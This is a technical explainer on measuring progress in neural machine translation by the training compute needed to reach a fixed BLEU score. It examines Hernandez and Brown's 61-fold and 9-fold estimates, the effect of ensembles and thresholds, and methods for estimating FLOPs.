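# Measuring progress in machine translation by the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score

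## Translation benchmarks, training compute and the idea of a fixed-score comparison

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Since the mid-2010s, the leading systems have been neural networks, which learn the task from millions of human-translated sentences. Training them takes an enormous amount of computation, so a newer method can improve on an older one by translating better or by reaching the same quality with less computation, and often it does both.

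Research papers on machine translation mostly report improvements in translation quality. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), both at OpenAI, instead took an older system's benchmark score as a fixed target and measured how much computation it took to train a newer system to reach it. For English-to-French translation, they found a 61-fold reduction in computation relative to a system from 2014 and a 9-fold reduction relative to one from 2016. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how the systems learn, how the score works and what counts as computation.

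### Learning from sentence pairs

The raw material is a parallel corpus, a long list of sentences in one language, each with its translation in the other. An encoder network turns the source sentence into vectors of numbers, and a decoder network produces the translation from them one word (or word fragment) at a time. At each position the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence S and the words of the translation so far. The probability of a whole translation T, with words t₁ to tₘ, is the product:

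p(T | S) = p(t₁ | S) × p(t₂ | S, t₁) × … × p(tₘ | S, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Training raises the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the corpus. For each batch of sentence pairs, the training program computes the probability of each human translation, works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each weight would alter that probability, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that raises it. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used batches of 128 sentences and went through 12 million sentence pairs seven and a half times, adjusting 384 million weights. To translate a new sentence, the trained network searches for an output with high probability, usually by beam search, which keeps a handful of partial translations, extends each by a word and discards all but the most probable.

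This procedure does not use the benchmark score. To measure the network's progress, experimenters save copies of it during training and score each copy's translations of a text that was not in the training data. A plot of those scores against the compute used up to each point is the model's learning curve.

### The WMT'14 English-French task

The benchmark text comes from the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which ran a yearly contest on shared data. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) describes that year's round, which drew 143 systems from 23 institutions across ten translation directions. Its English-French test set, part of newstest2014, has 3,003 sentences from online news stories. About half were written in English and translated into French, and the rest were written in French and translated into English.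 A system translating the set from English into French is therefore working from English that is itself a translation about half the time.

The organisers also supplied training data. For English and French it came to about 41 million sentence pairs, including 2 million from the European Parliament and nearly 13 million from the United Nations. Teams could use additional data but had to declare it. According to the call for entries, WMT's *translation task*, the organisers wanted to compare methods without differences in data affecting the results. Later users of the benchmark could choose their own training data. Sutskever and colleagues trained on a cleaned subset of 12 million pairs, while the systems of 2016 and 2017 trained on 36 million. The test set stayed the same, and without it one could hardly compare a 2014 system with a 2017 one.

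### BLEU

The usual score on newstest2014 is BLEU, which a group at IBM introduced in 2002. It runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the word sequences in a system's output overlap with those in a human translation of the same text, called the reference.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. Otherwise an output that consisted of "the" seven times over would have perfect single-word precision against almost any English reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

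BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output in words and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could raise its precision by translating only the easy parts.

If the reference is "the minister will meet the press on Monday morning" and the output is "the minister will meet the press Monday", all seven words of the output occur in the reference, so p₁ = 7/7. Only one of the output's six word pairs, "press Monday", has no match, so p₂ = 5/6. Likewise, p₃ = 4/5 and p₄ = 3/4. The product is 0.5, and its fourth root is about 0.841. The output has seven words and the reference has nine, so the brevity penalty is BP = e^(1 − 9/7), or about 0.751. The score is 100 × 0.751 × 0.841, or roughly 63, and the brevity penalty accounts for more than half of the loss.

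In practice, BLEU is unsuitable for scoring a single sentence this way, because a good translation without a four-word match would get zero. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) point out in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that BLEU is a measure for a whole test set. The scoring script adds up matches and n-grams over all the sentences before dividing. Scores on newstest2014 are far lower than 63. A conventional system built on phrase tables scored 33.30, and the best neural systems of 2017 scored a little above 41. BLEU is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and the WMT organisers based their official ranking on human judges.

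### Three systems

Most of the published estimates involve the same three systems. One is Seq2Seq, the 2014 system of Sutskever and colleagues. It uses two recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word while carrying along a running state. The first condenses the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and the second generates the translation from that vector. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of five separately trained Seq2Seq models scored 34.81 BLEU.

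GNMT, a 2016 system by Wu and colleagues at Google, is also recurrent but adds attention. For each output word, attention gives the decoder a weighted mix of the vectors for all the source words. A single model scored 39.92 BLEU after a final stage of training that directly optimized a metric closely related to BLEU.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which relies on attention alone and has no recurrence, so a chip can process all the words of a training sentence at once. The base model scored 38.1 BLEU and the big model scored 41.8.

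### Training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. This total is easily confused with a speed, because "FLOPS" with a capital S often means operations per second, the figure on a chip's data sheet. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 survey of large training runs, argued for using the total because it was more likely than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre to track how powerful a model is.

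Training compute totals are large, so researchers often give them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs. OpenAI compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour in a chart caption reproduced in AI Impacts' *trend in compute used in training for headline ai results*. Both units multiply a rate by a time to get a quantity. A teraflop/s-day is a thousandth of a petaflop/s-day. Vaswani and colleagues estimated 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs for the base Transformer, or 38 teraflop/s-days, and 1.4 × 10^20 for GNMT, or 1.6 petaflop/s-days.

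An ensemble's training compute is the sum over its members. The count covers only the final training run. Hernandez and Brown list this as one limitation of their method, because the trial runs before it can also use a lot of compute, and some inventions mainly reduce the compute spent on those trials.

### Two ways to compare learning curves

The base Transformer used 42 times less compute than GNMT, but it scored almost two points lower. Because both compute and score differ, these two results alone cannot show how much more efficient the Transformer is.

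One remedy is a fixed-score comparison. It takes a score, the threshold, and compares the compute that each system needs to reach it. The threshold is usually the final score of an older system, the baseline, and the result is the efficiency factor:

efficiency factor = baseline's training compute ÷ compute the newer system needs to reach the baseline's score

A factor of 10 means the newer system reaches the fixed score with a tenth of the compute the older one needs. A fixed-compute comparison instead gives both systems the same compute and compares their scores.

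Here is an invented pair of learning curves:

| Training compute (10^18 FLOPs) | Older system (BLEU) | Newer system (BLEU) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 29 | 9 |
| 2 | 25 | 32 | 7 |
| 4 | 29 | 34 | 5 |
| 8 | 32 | 35 | 3 |
| 16 | 34 | 35.5 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 35 | 35.8 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 35.5 | 36 | 0.5 |

In a fixed-score comparison, we choose a score and find the row in which each system reaches it. The older system reaches 35 BLEU at 32 units of compute and the newer one at 8, so the efficiency factor is 4. The factor is also 4 at 29 BLEU, which the older system reaches at 4 units and the newer one at 1. A fixed-compute comparison uses the two scores in a single row. The newer system is 9 points ahead at 1 unit and half a point ahead at 64 units.

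The new method therefore needs a quarter of the compute to reach any given score, yet its advantage in BLEU nearly disappears. Both results are correct because learning curves flatten, and where they are flat, even a large reduction in compute corresponds to a very small difference in score. The new method would look like a breakthrough from the top row alone and barely worth adopting from the bottom row alone. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the efficiency factor is the horizontal distance between the curves and the difference in BLEU is the vertical distance.

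Flat curves also make the efficiency factor sensitive to small scoring errors. If a quirk of scoring puts the baseline at 35.5 BLEU instead of the correct 35, the newer system needs 16 units of compute instead of 8 to match it, and the factor drops from 4 to 2. At a threshold of 36, the factor can't be calculated because the older system never reaches that score. Hernandez and Brown emphasize this last limitation. The first system to reach a score has no earlier system to be compared with, and they suspect that reaching scores for the first time accounts for more of the progress in AI than later reductions in the compute needed.

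A single factor also doesn't show whether the newer system is more accurate at every amount of training compute, as it is in the invented example. Hernandez and Brown found that this was true of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, when compared with the 2012 network AlexNet. VGG-11, another successor, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to get to each level that AlexNet reached. A table of final scores would show only the improvement in accuracy. The curves of two systems can also cross, in which case the factor depends on the chosen threshold.

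### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by how much computation they need. Sorting algorithms are easy to compare this way because every correct one produces the same sorted list, and only the work differs. To sort a list of n items, simple methods take a number of steps proportional to n², while quicksort takes on average a number proportional to n log n. Ignoring constant factors, a million items would take about 10^12 steps with a simple method and 2 × 10^7 with quicksort.

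Hernandez and Brown's main precedent is mixed-integer programming, which is messier and closer to machine learning. It is the search for the best plan under linear constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, as in deciding which coal mines to close. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a test that Bixby ran in late 2007 on 1,892 problems from industry and academia. Bixby ran twelve successive releases of the commercial solver CPLEX on every problem, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per run. He then took the geometric mean of the ratios of solving times between each release and the next, and multiplied these means together. The result was a speed-up of more than 29,000 times from software alone. Later releases of another solver, Gurobi, added a further factor of 16.2.

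Together that makes a factor of about 470,000, or nearly nineteen doublings. Hernandez and Brown plotted the releases by date and found a doubling every 13 months over 21 years. They credit Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, with a factor of about 1,500 over the same period. Progress was uneven, and one CPLEX release in 1998 was more than ten times faster than the one before, after its developers had built in decades of theory that commercial solvers had left unused.

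Hernandez and Brown give several reasons not to rely too heavily on this example. Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and had a motive to find large gains. The time limit, however, reduced the measured progress, because an old solver that would have needed a week was recorded as taking 30,000 seconds. They also knew of no related field with a larger gain over those years. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) report a less dramatic case in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*. They compared new programs for logic problems on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old programs on new computers, and found that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. They concede that the two effects cannot be fully separated, because programmers write for the chips they have. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises a survey of algorithms in general, which found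 that a minority, 30 to 43 per cent, had outpaced hardware on problems of size one million.

Unlike sorting a list, translation has only approximate solutions, and there is no agreed measure of how hard a text is to translate. Hernandez and Brown therefore held performance constant and compared the compute needed to reach it. They had several objections to the usual practice of reporting ever higher scores. Raising accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent is much more impressive than raising it from 89 to 94, though both are gains of five points. Scores on different tasks are in different units, so they can't be combined into an overall measure of progress. A record score may be due as much to more compute as to a better method, and most papers do not separate the two. Benchmarks also stop being useful sooner than they used to. Systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten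 digits, and nine months on the language benchmark GLUE. A ratio of compute at least has the same meaning on every task, though it is still affected by any flaws in the score used to set the threshold.

They counted operations rather than parameters or memory because, in their experience, arithmetic usually limited research. Cost in dollars would also have reflected cheaper chips and lower cloud prices. They chose training over inference, the running of a finished model, because they cared more about which systems could be built than about what those systems cost to run. That choice suits a study of research progress better than it suits the operator of a translation service. OpenAI had itself noted in 2018 that most neural-network computation went into running models, not training them.

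## How the 61-fold and 9-fold estimates were made

The 61-fold and 9-fold figures are one-line calculations in an appendix, and each combines two existing compute estimates with a single point on a Transformer learning curve. For image classification, Hernandez and Brown trained more than a dozen networks and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet, but they ran no such experiment for translation.

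### The two calculations

For the 61-fold estimate, the threshold is Seq2Seq's 34.8 BLEU and the newer system is the base Transformer:

4.0 × 10^19 ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

The estimate divides Seq2Seq's training compute by the compute the base Transformer needed to match its score. The Transformer's full training run took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs, and the model matched Seq2Seq around 20 per cent of the way through, so it needed about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOPs.

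For the 9-fold estimate, the threshold is GNMT's 39.92 BLEU and the newer system is the big Transformer:

1.4 × 10^20 ÷ (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) = 9

The big Transformer matched GNMT after 1.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, 68 per cent of the 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs used in its full run.

The appendix's explanation of this second formula contains two wrong names, though they do not affect the result. Hernandez and Brown write that the base Transformer reached Seq2Seq level 68 per cent of the way through its run, but it was the big Transformer, and it reached GNMT level. The formula uses the big model's compute, and the base model finished at 38.1 BLEU, so it never reached GNMT's 39.92. In a table released with the paper, OpenAI lists the big Transformer against GNMT at 181 teraflop/s-days, which is 68 per cent of the 266 in its full run.

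The 0.20 and the 0.68 came from Niki Parmar, a co-author of the Transformer paper, whom Hernandez and Brown thank for the relevant points on the learning curves. Vaswani and colleagues published final scores but no learning curves, so readers can't check either fraction against the paper. TheSeq2Seq estimate depends much more on its fraction than the GNMT estimate does. Counting the big Transformer's whole training run lowers the GNMT factor only from 9 to 6, but counting the whole run for Seq2Seq lowers that factor from 61 to 12. If the Transformer had matched Seq2Seq's score 15 per cent of the way through training, the factor would be 81, and at 25 per cent it would be 48.

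A fifth of the base model's run is 20,000 of its 100,000 training steps. At about 25,000 English tokens (words or word fragments) per step, the model had processed about 500 million tokens by then. Each Seq2Seq network processed about 2.3 billion English words, going through 304 million words seven and a half times. The Transformer's training corpus had 36 million sentence pairs, or roughly 900 million English words if its sentences were as long as those in Seq2Seq's data. So the base Transformer probably passed Seq2Seq's score before it had seen its whole corpus once.

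### What the 61 consists of

The 61-fold factor is a product of three numbers:

61 ≈ 2.4 × 5 × 5

The 61-fold estimate is 2.4 × 5 × 5. A full training run took about 8.0 × 10^18 FLOPs for a single Seq2Seq network and 3.3 × 10^18 for the base Transformer, a ratio of 2.4. One factor of five is included because an ensemble of five Seq2Seq networks scored the 34.81 BLEU, and the other because the Transformer passed that score a fifth of the way through its run. The 9-fold estimate involves no ensemble. It multiplies the ratio between full runs, 6.1, by 1.5 to account for reaching the target score before the end of the run.

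Hernandez and Brown do not mention multiplying by the number of networks. They attribute the figure of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOPs to *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI's survey of large training runs, but the figure is not there. For Seq2Seq, the survey gives 0.085 petaflop/s-days from counting operations and 0.093 from the training time and an assumed utilization. The larger estimate equals 93 teraflop/s-days, or 8.0 × 10^18 FLOPs, and OpenAI says in a footnote that the survey does not account for ensembles. The table OpenAI released with the efficiency paper two years later lists "Seq2Seq (Ensemble)" at 465 teraflop/s-days, which is 4.0 × 10^19 FLOPs and exactly 5 × 93. The multiplication by five is therefore an inference, though it is hard to see where else the 465 could have come from. Starting from 0.085 would have given a factor of 56 instead of 61.

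Is it fair to charge Seq2Seq for all five networks? By the rules of a fixed-score comparison it is. The ensemble is what scored 34.81, and no single Seq2Seq network got near it. But an ensemble is an expensive way to gain a few points of BLEU, as the scores that Sutskever and colleagues reported for smaller ensembles show:

| Seq2Seq networks | BLEU | Training compute (FLOPs) | Efficiency factor of the base Transformer |
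|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.59 | 8.0 × 10^18 | at least 12 |
| 2 | 33.27 | 1.6 × 10^19 | at least 24 |
| 5 | 34.81 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 61 |

The bounds in the last column come from the one known point on the Transformer's curve. The base model reached 34.81 BLEU with 6.6 × 10^17 FLOPs. Assuming that its score rose as it trained, it needed no more compute than that to reach 30.59. The factor at 30.59 is therefore at least 8.0 × 10^18 ÷ 6.6 × 10^17, or 12.

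The true value could be much higher, depending on how steeply the curve rose early on. For the factor to be 61 at this score too, the Transformer would have had to reach 30.59 BLEU after 4 per cent of its run, or 4,000 steps. At that point its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) had just finished its initial increase. This seems too early, so the factor for a single Seq2Seq network is probably between 12 and 61.

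The threshold also depends on how widely the ensemble searches when it translates. The five networks scored 34.81 with a beam of twelve partial translations and 33.00 with a beam of one. Their training compute is the same in both cases, and the method does not count the extra computation of the wider search.

For GNMT, however, Hernandez and Brown used a single model's score, 39.92 BLEU, as the baseline. Google also reported an ensemble of eight GNMT models that scored 41.16 and took 1.1 × 10^21 FLOPs to train. The big Transformer beat that score with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, so using the ensemble as the baseline would have given a factor of at least 48. The factors are 61 and at least 48 when both baselines are ensembles, and at least 12 and 9 when both are single models. Much of the gap between 61 and 9 comes from comparing an ensemble with a single model, so the two figures don't show that most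 of the saving came between 2014 and 2016.

### Crossing the threshold early

The factor of five that comes from the new system reaching the old score early in its run is less troubling, because a fixed-score comparison is meant to count only the compute used up to that point. Still, Vaswani and colleagues did not design their run to stop there, and a run designed for that purpose would probably have used less compute.

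One reason is the learning rate, which in the Transformer's schedule rises for the first 4,000 steps and then falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. At step 20,000 it was still √5, or about 2.2, times as high as at step 100,000. Networks usually improve when the learning rate comes down, and in a run planned for 20,000 steps it could have come down sooner.

At first, many of the networks in Hernandez and Brown's image experiments reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), because the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at that point. They replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 but hardly changed final accuracy.

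A model's size also affects how much compute it needs to reach a given score. Shrinking ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier, to suit AlexNet's level of accuracy cut the compute needed to reach that level by a factor of 2.1. A Transformer smaller than the base model might likewise have reached 34.8 BLEU with less compute.

They also note that researchers usually tune a model for its final performance, so only the old system is tuned for the old system's score. All this suggests that 6.6 × 10^17 FLOPs is more than a Transformer needed, which would make 61 too low for the ensemble baseline. One complication is that Vaswani and colleagues got their published scores by averaging the weights of several late copies of the model, which tends to raise scores, and Hernandez and Brown do not say whether Parmar's intermediate scores also used averaging.

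### Other possible baselines

Vaswani and colleagues list the scores and estimated training compute of several systems other than Seq2Seq and GNMT, for both English-French and English-German. These systems have no crossing points, but each scored lower than the Transformer beside it in the table below. Using the compute from that Transformer's whole training run therefore gives a lower bound on the efficiency factor.

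| Baseline | Task | BLEU | Training compute (FLOPs) | Transformer | Efficiency factor, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | English-German | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | base | 2.9 |
| MoE | English-German | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | base | 6.1 |
| GNMT | English-German | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | base | 7.0 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | English-German | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | base | 23 |
| GNMT ensemble | English-German | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | base | 55 |
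| Deep-Att | English-French | 39.2 | 1.0 × 10^20 | big | 4.3 |
| MoE | English-French | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 | big | 5.2 |
| GNMT | English-French | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 | big | 6.1 |
| ConvS2S | English-French | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 | big | 6.5 |
| Deep-Att ensemble | English-French | 40.4 | 8.0 × 10^20 | big | 35 |
| GNMT ensemble | English-French | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 | big | 48 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | English-French | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 | big | 52 |

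ConvS2S uses convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, instead of recurrence. MoE ("mixture of experts") is a recurrent system with many subnetworks, only a few of which run for each word. Deep-Att is a recurrent system with unusually many layers. The base Transformer scored 27.3 on English-German, and the big Transformer scored 41.8 on English-French.

The single models give bounds between 2.9 and 7.0, and the ensembles give bounds between 23 and 55. Each ensemble took about eight times as much compute as the corresponding single model and scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher. Using an ensemble therefore changes the bound far more than switching architectures does. Among single English-French models, the bound varies only from 4.3 to 6.5, so the 9-fold figure would have been much the same if Hernandez and Brown had used MoE or ConvS2S instead of GNMT.

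These are only bounds, and some are uninformative. If the big Transformer replaces the base model as the newer system for English-German, the ratio for single-model ConvS2S is 0.4. The big model finished more than three points above ConvS2S and presumably passed ConvS2S's score long before training ended, so the ratio does not mean that the Transformer was less efficient.

For 2014 there are more baselines to choose from. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio published a recurrent translation system with attention in the same month as Seq2Seq. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 0.018 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, but warned that its estimates for such small runs were less certain. Sutskever and colleagues list the system's score as 28.45. By the same reasoning as before, the Transformer's factor at that score is at least 2.4. This is a very weak bound, because 28.45 is more than six points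 below the only early score with a crossing point.

The best English-French entry in the 2014 WMT contest, a conventional phrase-based system, scored 37.0 by the same scoring method, higher than Seq2Seq's 34.81. Seq2Seq mattered because it was a purely neural system that beat a phrase-based one on a large task. The 61-fold estimate measures progress since that kind of system arrived, not the reduction in compute needed to match the best translation of 2014.

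### Easy and hard thresholds

Changing the baseline usually changes the threshold too, which separately affects the estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, argue that the result of a fixed-score comparison depends heavily on how difficult the score is to reach. An old method can reach an easy threshold with a moderate amount of extra compute, so the new method appears to save little. But the old method may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard threshold, and the comparison then attributes nearly all of the improvement to the new method.

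To show the size of the effect, they fitted a statistical model to published results for more than a hundred image classifiers. The model predicts accuracy from training compute, the amount of data and the year. From it they calculated how quickly the compute needed for a given accuracy was falling:

| Accuracy held fixed | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
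| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Progress looks more than eleven times as fast at the bottom of the table as at the top. Almost all of the change comes in the last row. Between 60 and 84 per cent, the halving time falls by less than a third. In the fitted model, accuracy is the product of a compute term and a data term, and neither can exceed 1, so the data term limits accuracy however much compute is used. With the paper's central estimates and a training set the size of ImageNet (the usual image benchmark), that limit is about 86 per cent for the methods of 2012. Those methods could not reach 88 per cent with any amount of compute, so small increases in the limit look like enormous savings in compute. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against trusting the model far outside the range of its data.

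Hernandez and Brown had the same concern and tried a second threshold for images. They found a 44-fold reduction in compute at AlexNet's accuracy and a 10-fold reduction at ResNet-50's over a shorter period, which implied nearly the same pace of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu still think AlexNet's accuracy was a low enough threshold to make progress look slower than it was. These results suggest that the choice of threshold makes a moderate difference in the middle of the range and a huge one near the limit of what the older methods could do.

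If this argument is right, the Transformer's advantage over any given older system should be larger at 39.92 BLEU than at 34.8. The published factors are 9 at 39.92 and 61 at 34.8, but they do not contradict the argument, because they compare the Transformer with different older systems. A proper test would need the early part of GNMT's learning curve, to show how much compute GNMT took to reach 34.8. The Transformer's factor over GNMT at that score could then be compared with the factor of 9 at 39.92.

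Another weakness is that the baseline includes training that barely improved AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown explain in a footnote that AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and that the other 28 raised it only to 79.1 per cent. If AlexNet's creators had stopped at epoch 62, the estimated saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown thought they could not correct for this without making the measurement much more complicated to explain, so they flagged it as a limitation.

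The same problem is worse for the Seq2Seq ensemble. Its last three networks account for 60 per cent of the baseline's compute and 1.5 points of its BLEU score. In both cases, compute that the older team used for a very small gain adds to the measured progress of a later team.

### Scores that nobody had reached before

Hernandez and Brown believe that their method understates progress because it leaves out the advances needed to reach a score for the first time. To estimate how much it misses, they consider how much compute earlier methods would have needed to reach the same score if scaled up. One such method is DQN, a 2013 network that learned to play Atari games. They suggest that scaling up DQN until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Compared with brute-force search, which is older still, the saving becomes astronomical.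 They think that new capabilities in the years they studied might be worth a factor of 100 or more on top of the savings they measured.

Hernandez and Brown name Seq2Seq as one of these new capabilities. The 61-fold estimate uses Seq2Seq as its baseline, so it leaves out any compute Seq2Seq saved compared with a scaled-up version of earlier neural translators. It also leaves out the top of the Transformer's learning curve, since no earlier single model had reached 41.8 BLEU on this test. They suggest filling such gaps by extrapolating an older system's learning curve to the new score. They add that the answer will sometimes be too large to mean much, and that it is then better to look at the whole curve.

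Hernandez and Brown disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu less than it seems. Both pairs recognise that the factor becomes extremely large when the old method cannot reach the threshold. Hernandez and Brown regard this as real progress that their figures miss, while Erdil and Besiroglu regard it as a reason not to infer a general rate of progress from any one threshold. Both points are sound. But the argument from new capabilities concerns scores above the threshold, so it cannot establish how much compute the Transformer saved at 34.8 BLEU or whether an ensemble was the right comparison.

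Hernandez and Brown also estimate the growth between 2012 and 2018 in "effective compute", meaning the compute that the methods of 2012 would have needed to do the same work. They multiply a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain on images, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. They call this section more speculative than the rest. They cite the roughly 60-fold gain in translation over three years as one reason for thinking that 25 is too low. This argument does not depend on the ensemble, since even a 12-fold gain in three years is faster than a 25-fold gain in six.

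### The public tracker

Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that they had few data points and hoped to collect more. When the paper came out in May 2020, OpenAI announced that it would keep a public record of the least compute needed to reach certain scores, starting with image classification and translation. It invited other researchers to submit results. The record is a small GitHub repository, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020) ("SOTA" means "state of the art"). Entrants could train only on ImageNet for image classification but on any data for translation, though OpenAI left open the possibility of separate translation categories later. The repository's links labelled as the source for the Transformer's figures mistakenly lead to a paper about an image classifier.

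As of January 2025, the repository had last been changed on 1 June 2020, about seven weeks after its creation. A copy from June 2025 has the same two translation comparisons as at the start. One compares Seq2Seq with the base Transformer, and the other compares GNMT with the big Transformer.

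## Counting the training compute

The FLOP totals for Seq2Seq, GNMT and the Transformer are all estimates. Such estimates can come from counting the multiplications and additions that a model's design calls for, or from multiplying the time the chips ran by their speed. Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold figure uses chip time for both Seq2Seq and the Transformer, but it discounts the chips' speed only for Seq2Seq. Treating both systems alike gives a ratio of about 60 by counting operations and about 185 by chip time.

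### Counting operations

Nearly all of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying numbers by weights. When a token passes forward through the network, each weight it meets takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. The backward pass costs about twice as much. For each weight, the training program does one multiply-add to find how the weight should change and another to carry the error back to the layer before. That makes six FLOPs per weight per token:

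training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights a token meets, and D is the number of tokens in the whole run, counting repeats.

N can be much smaller than the model's parameter count. A translation model has an embedding table with one vector for every word in its vocabulary. Looking up a word's vector involves no multiplication, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a large database of AI models, counts embeddings as zero FLOPs. Each token also uses only part of the network, because source tokens pass only through the encoder and target tokens only through the decoder.

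The Transformer is easy to count. Let d be the length of the vector that represents each token, 512 in the base model and 1,024 in the big one. An attention block has four weight matrices of size d × d. A feed-forward block has two of size d × 4d. Each encoder layer has one block of each kind and so 12d² weights. Each decoder layer has a second attention block, which makes 16d². With six layers of each and an output layer that scores 32,000 word fragments:

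N = 6 × 12d² + 6 × 16d² + 32,000d = 168d² + 32,000d

This comes to 60 million weights for the base model and 209 million for the big model. Vaswani and colleagues used batches of about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. D is therefore 2.5 × 10^9 token pairs for the base model, which trained for 100,000 steps, and 7.5 × 10^9 for the big model, which trained for 300,000. The total training compute is 9.1 × 10^17 FLOPs for the base model and 9.4 × 10^18 FLOPs for the big model.

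The formula leaves out small items, such as the products between tokens inside an attention block. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) counted 6.2 × 10^9 FLOPs for one forward pass of the base Transformer over a 50-token sentence and a 50-token translation, of which the weights account for 6.0 × 10^9. The multiplier of 6 is less certain for recurrent networks, for which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends the equivalent of 7.

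### Chip time and utilization

When a paper doesn't describe the model well enough to count operations, it may still say what hardware the team used and for how long:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the speed a chip would reach if every core did a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle. In practice, the cores spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) measured how fast language models ran on NVIDIA's K40, a graphics processor (GPU) with a peak of 4.29 teraflop/s (1 teraflop/s is 10^12 operations a second). Ordinary recurrent models ran at 1.07 to 1.29 teraflop/s, which is 25 to 30 per cent of peak speed, or utilization. Their own mixture-of-experts models ranged from 17 to 36 per cent.

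Hardware utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, is rarely measured, so estimators usually assume a value. OpenAI assumed 33 per cent for GPUs in its 2018 survey. For AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five to six days, this gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, compared with 0.0054 from counting operations. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of 2 to 3 overall, and warned that estimates based on GPU time could easily be off by a factor of 2, or occasionally more.

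Epoch AI now counts operations whenever a paper gives enough detail, because doing so avoids guessing utilization. Otherwise it assumes utilization of 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. When it compared the two methods on a handful of models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It labels an estimate "confident" if it has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if the same chance applies to a factor of 10, and "speculative" if it applies to a factor of 31.

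An efficiency factor is the ratio of two compute estimates, so consistency between them matters more than the accuracy of either. If both are too high or too low by the same factor, the errors cancel, but if one is 3 times too high and the other 3 times too low, the result is off by a factor of 9.

### Four figures for the big Transformer

| Estimate | Method | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
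| Vaswani and colleagues | chip time at 9.5 teraflop/s per chip | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| OpenAI | probably chip time at a third of that speed | 7.7 × 10^18 |
| Epoch AI | operation count | 7.0 × 10^18 |
| The count above | operation count | 9.4 × 10^18 |

The big Transformer model trained on eight P100 chips for 3.5 days. At 9.5 teraflop/s per chip, that is 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. OpenAI lists the Transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days without showing its calculation, but this is a third of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, to the precision given. The figures probably differ because OpenAI applied its usual utilization of 33 per cent and Vaswani and colleagues applied none.

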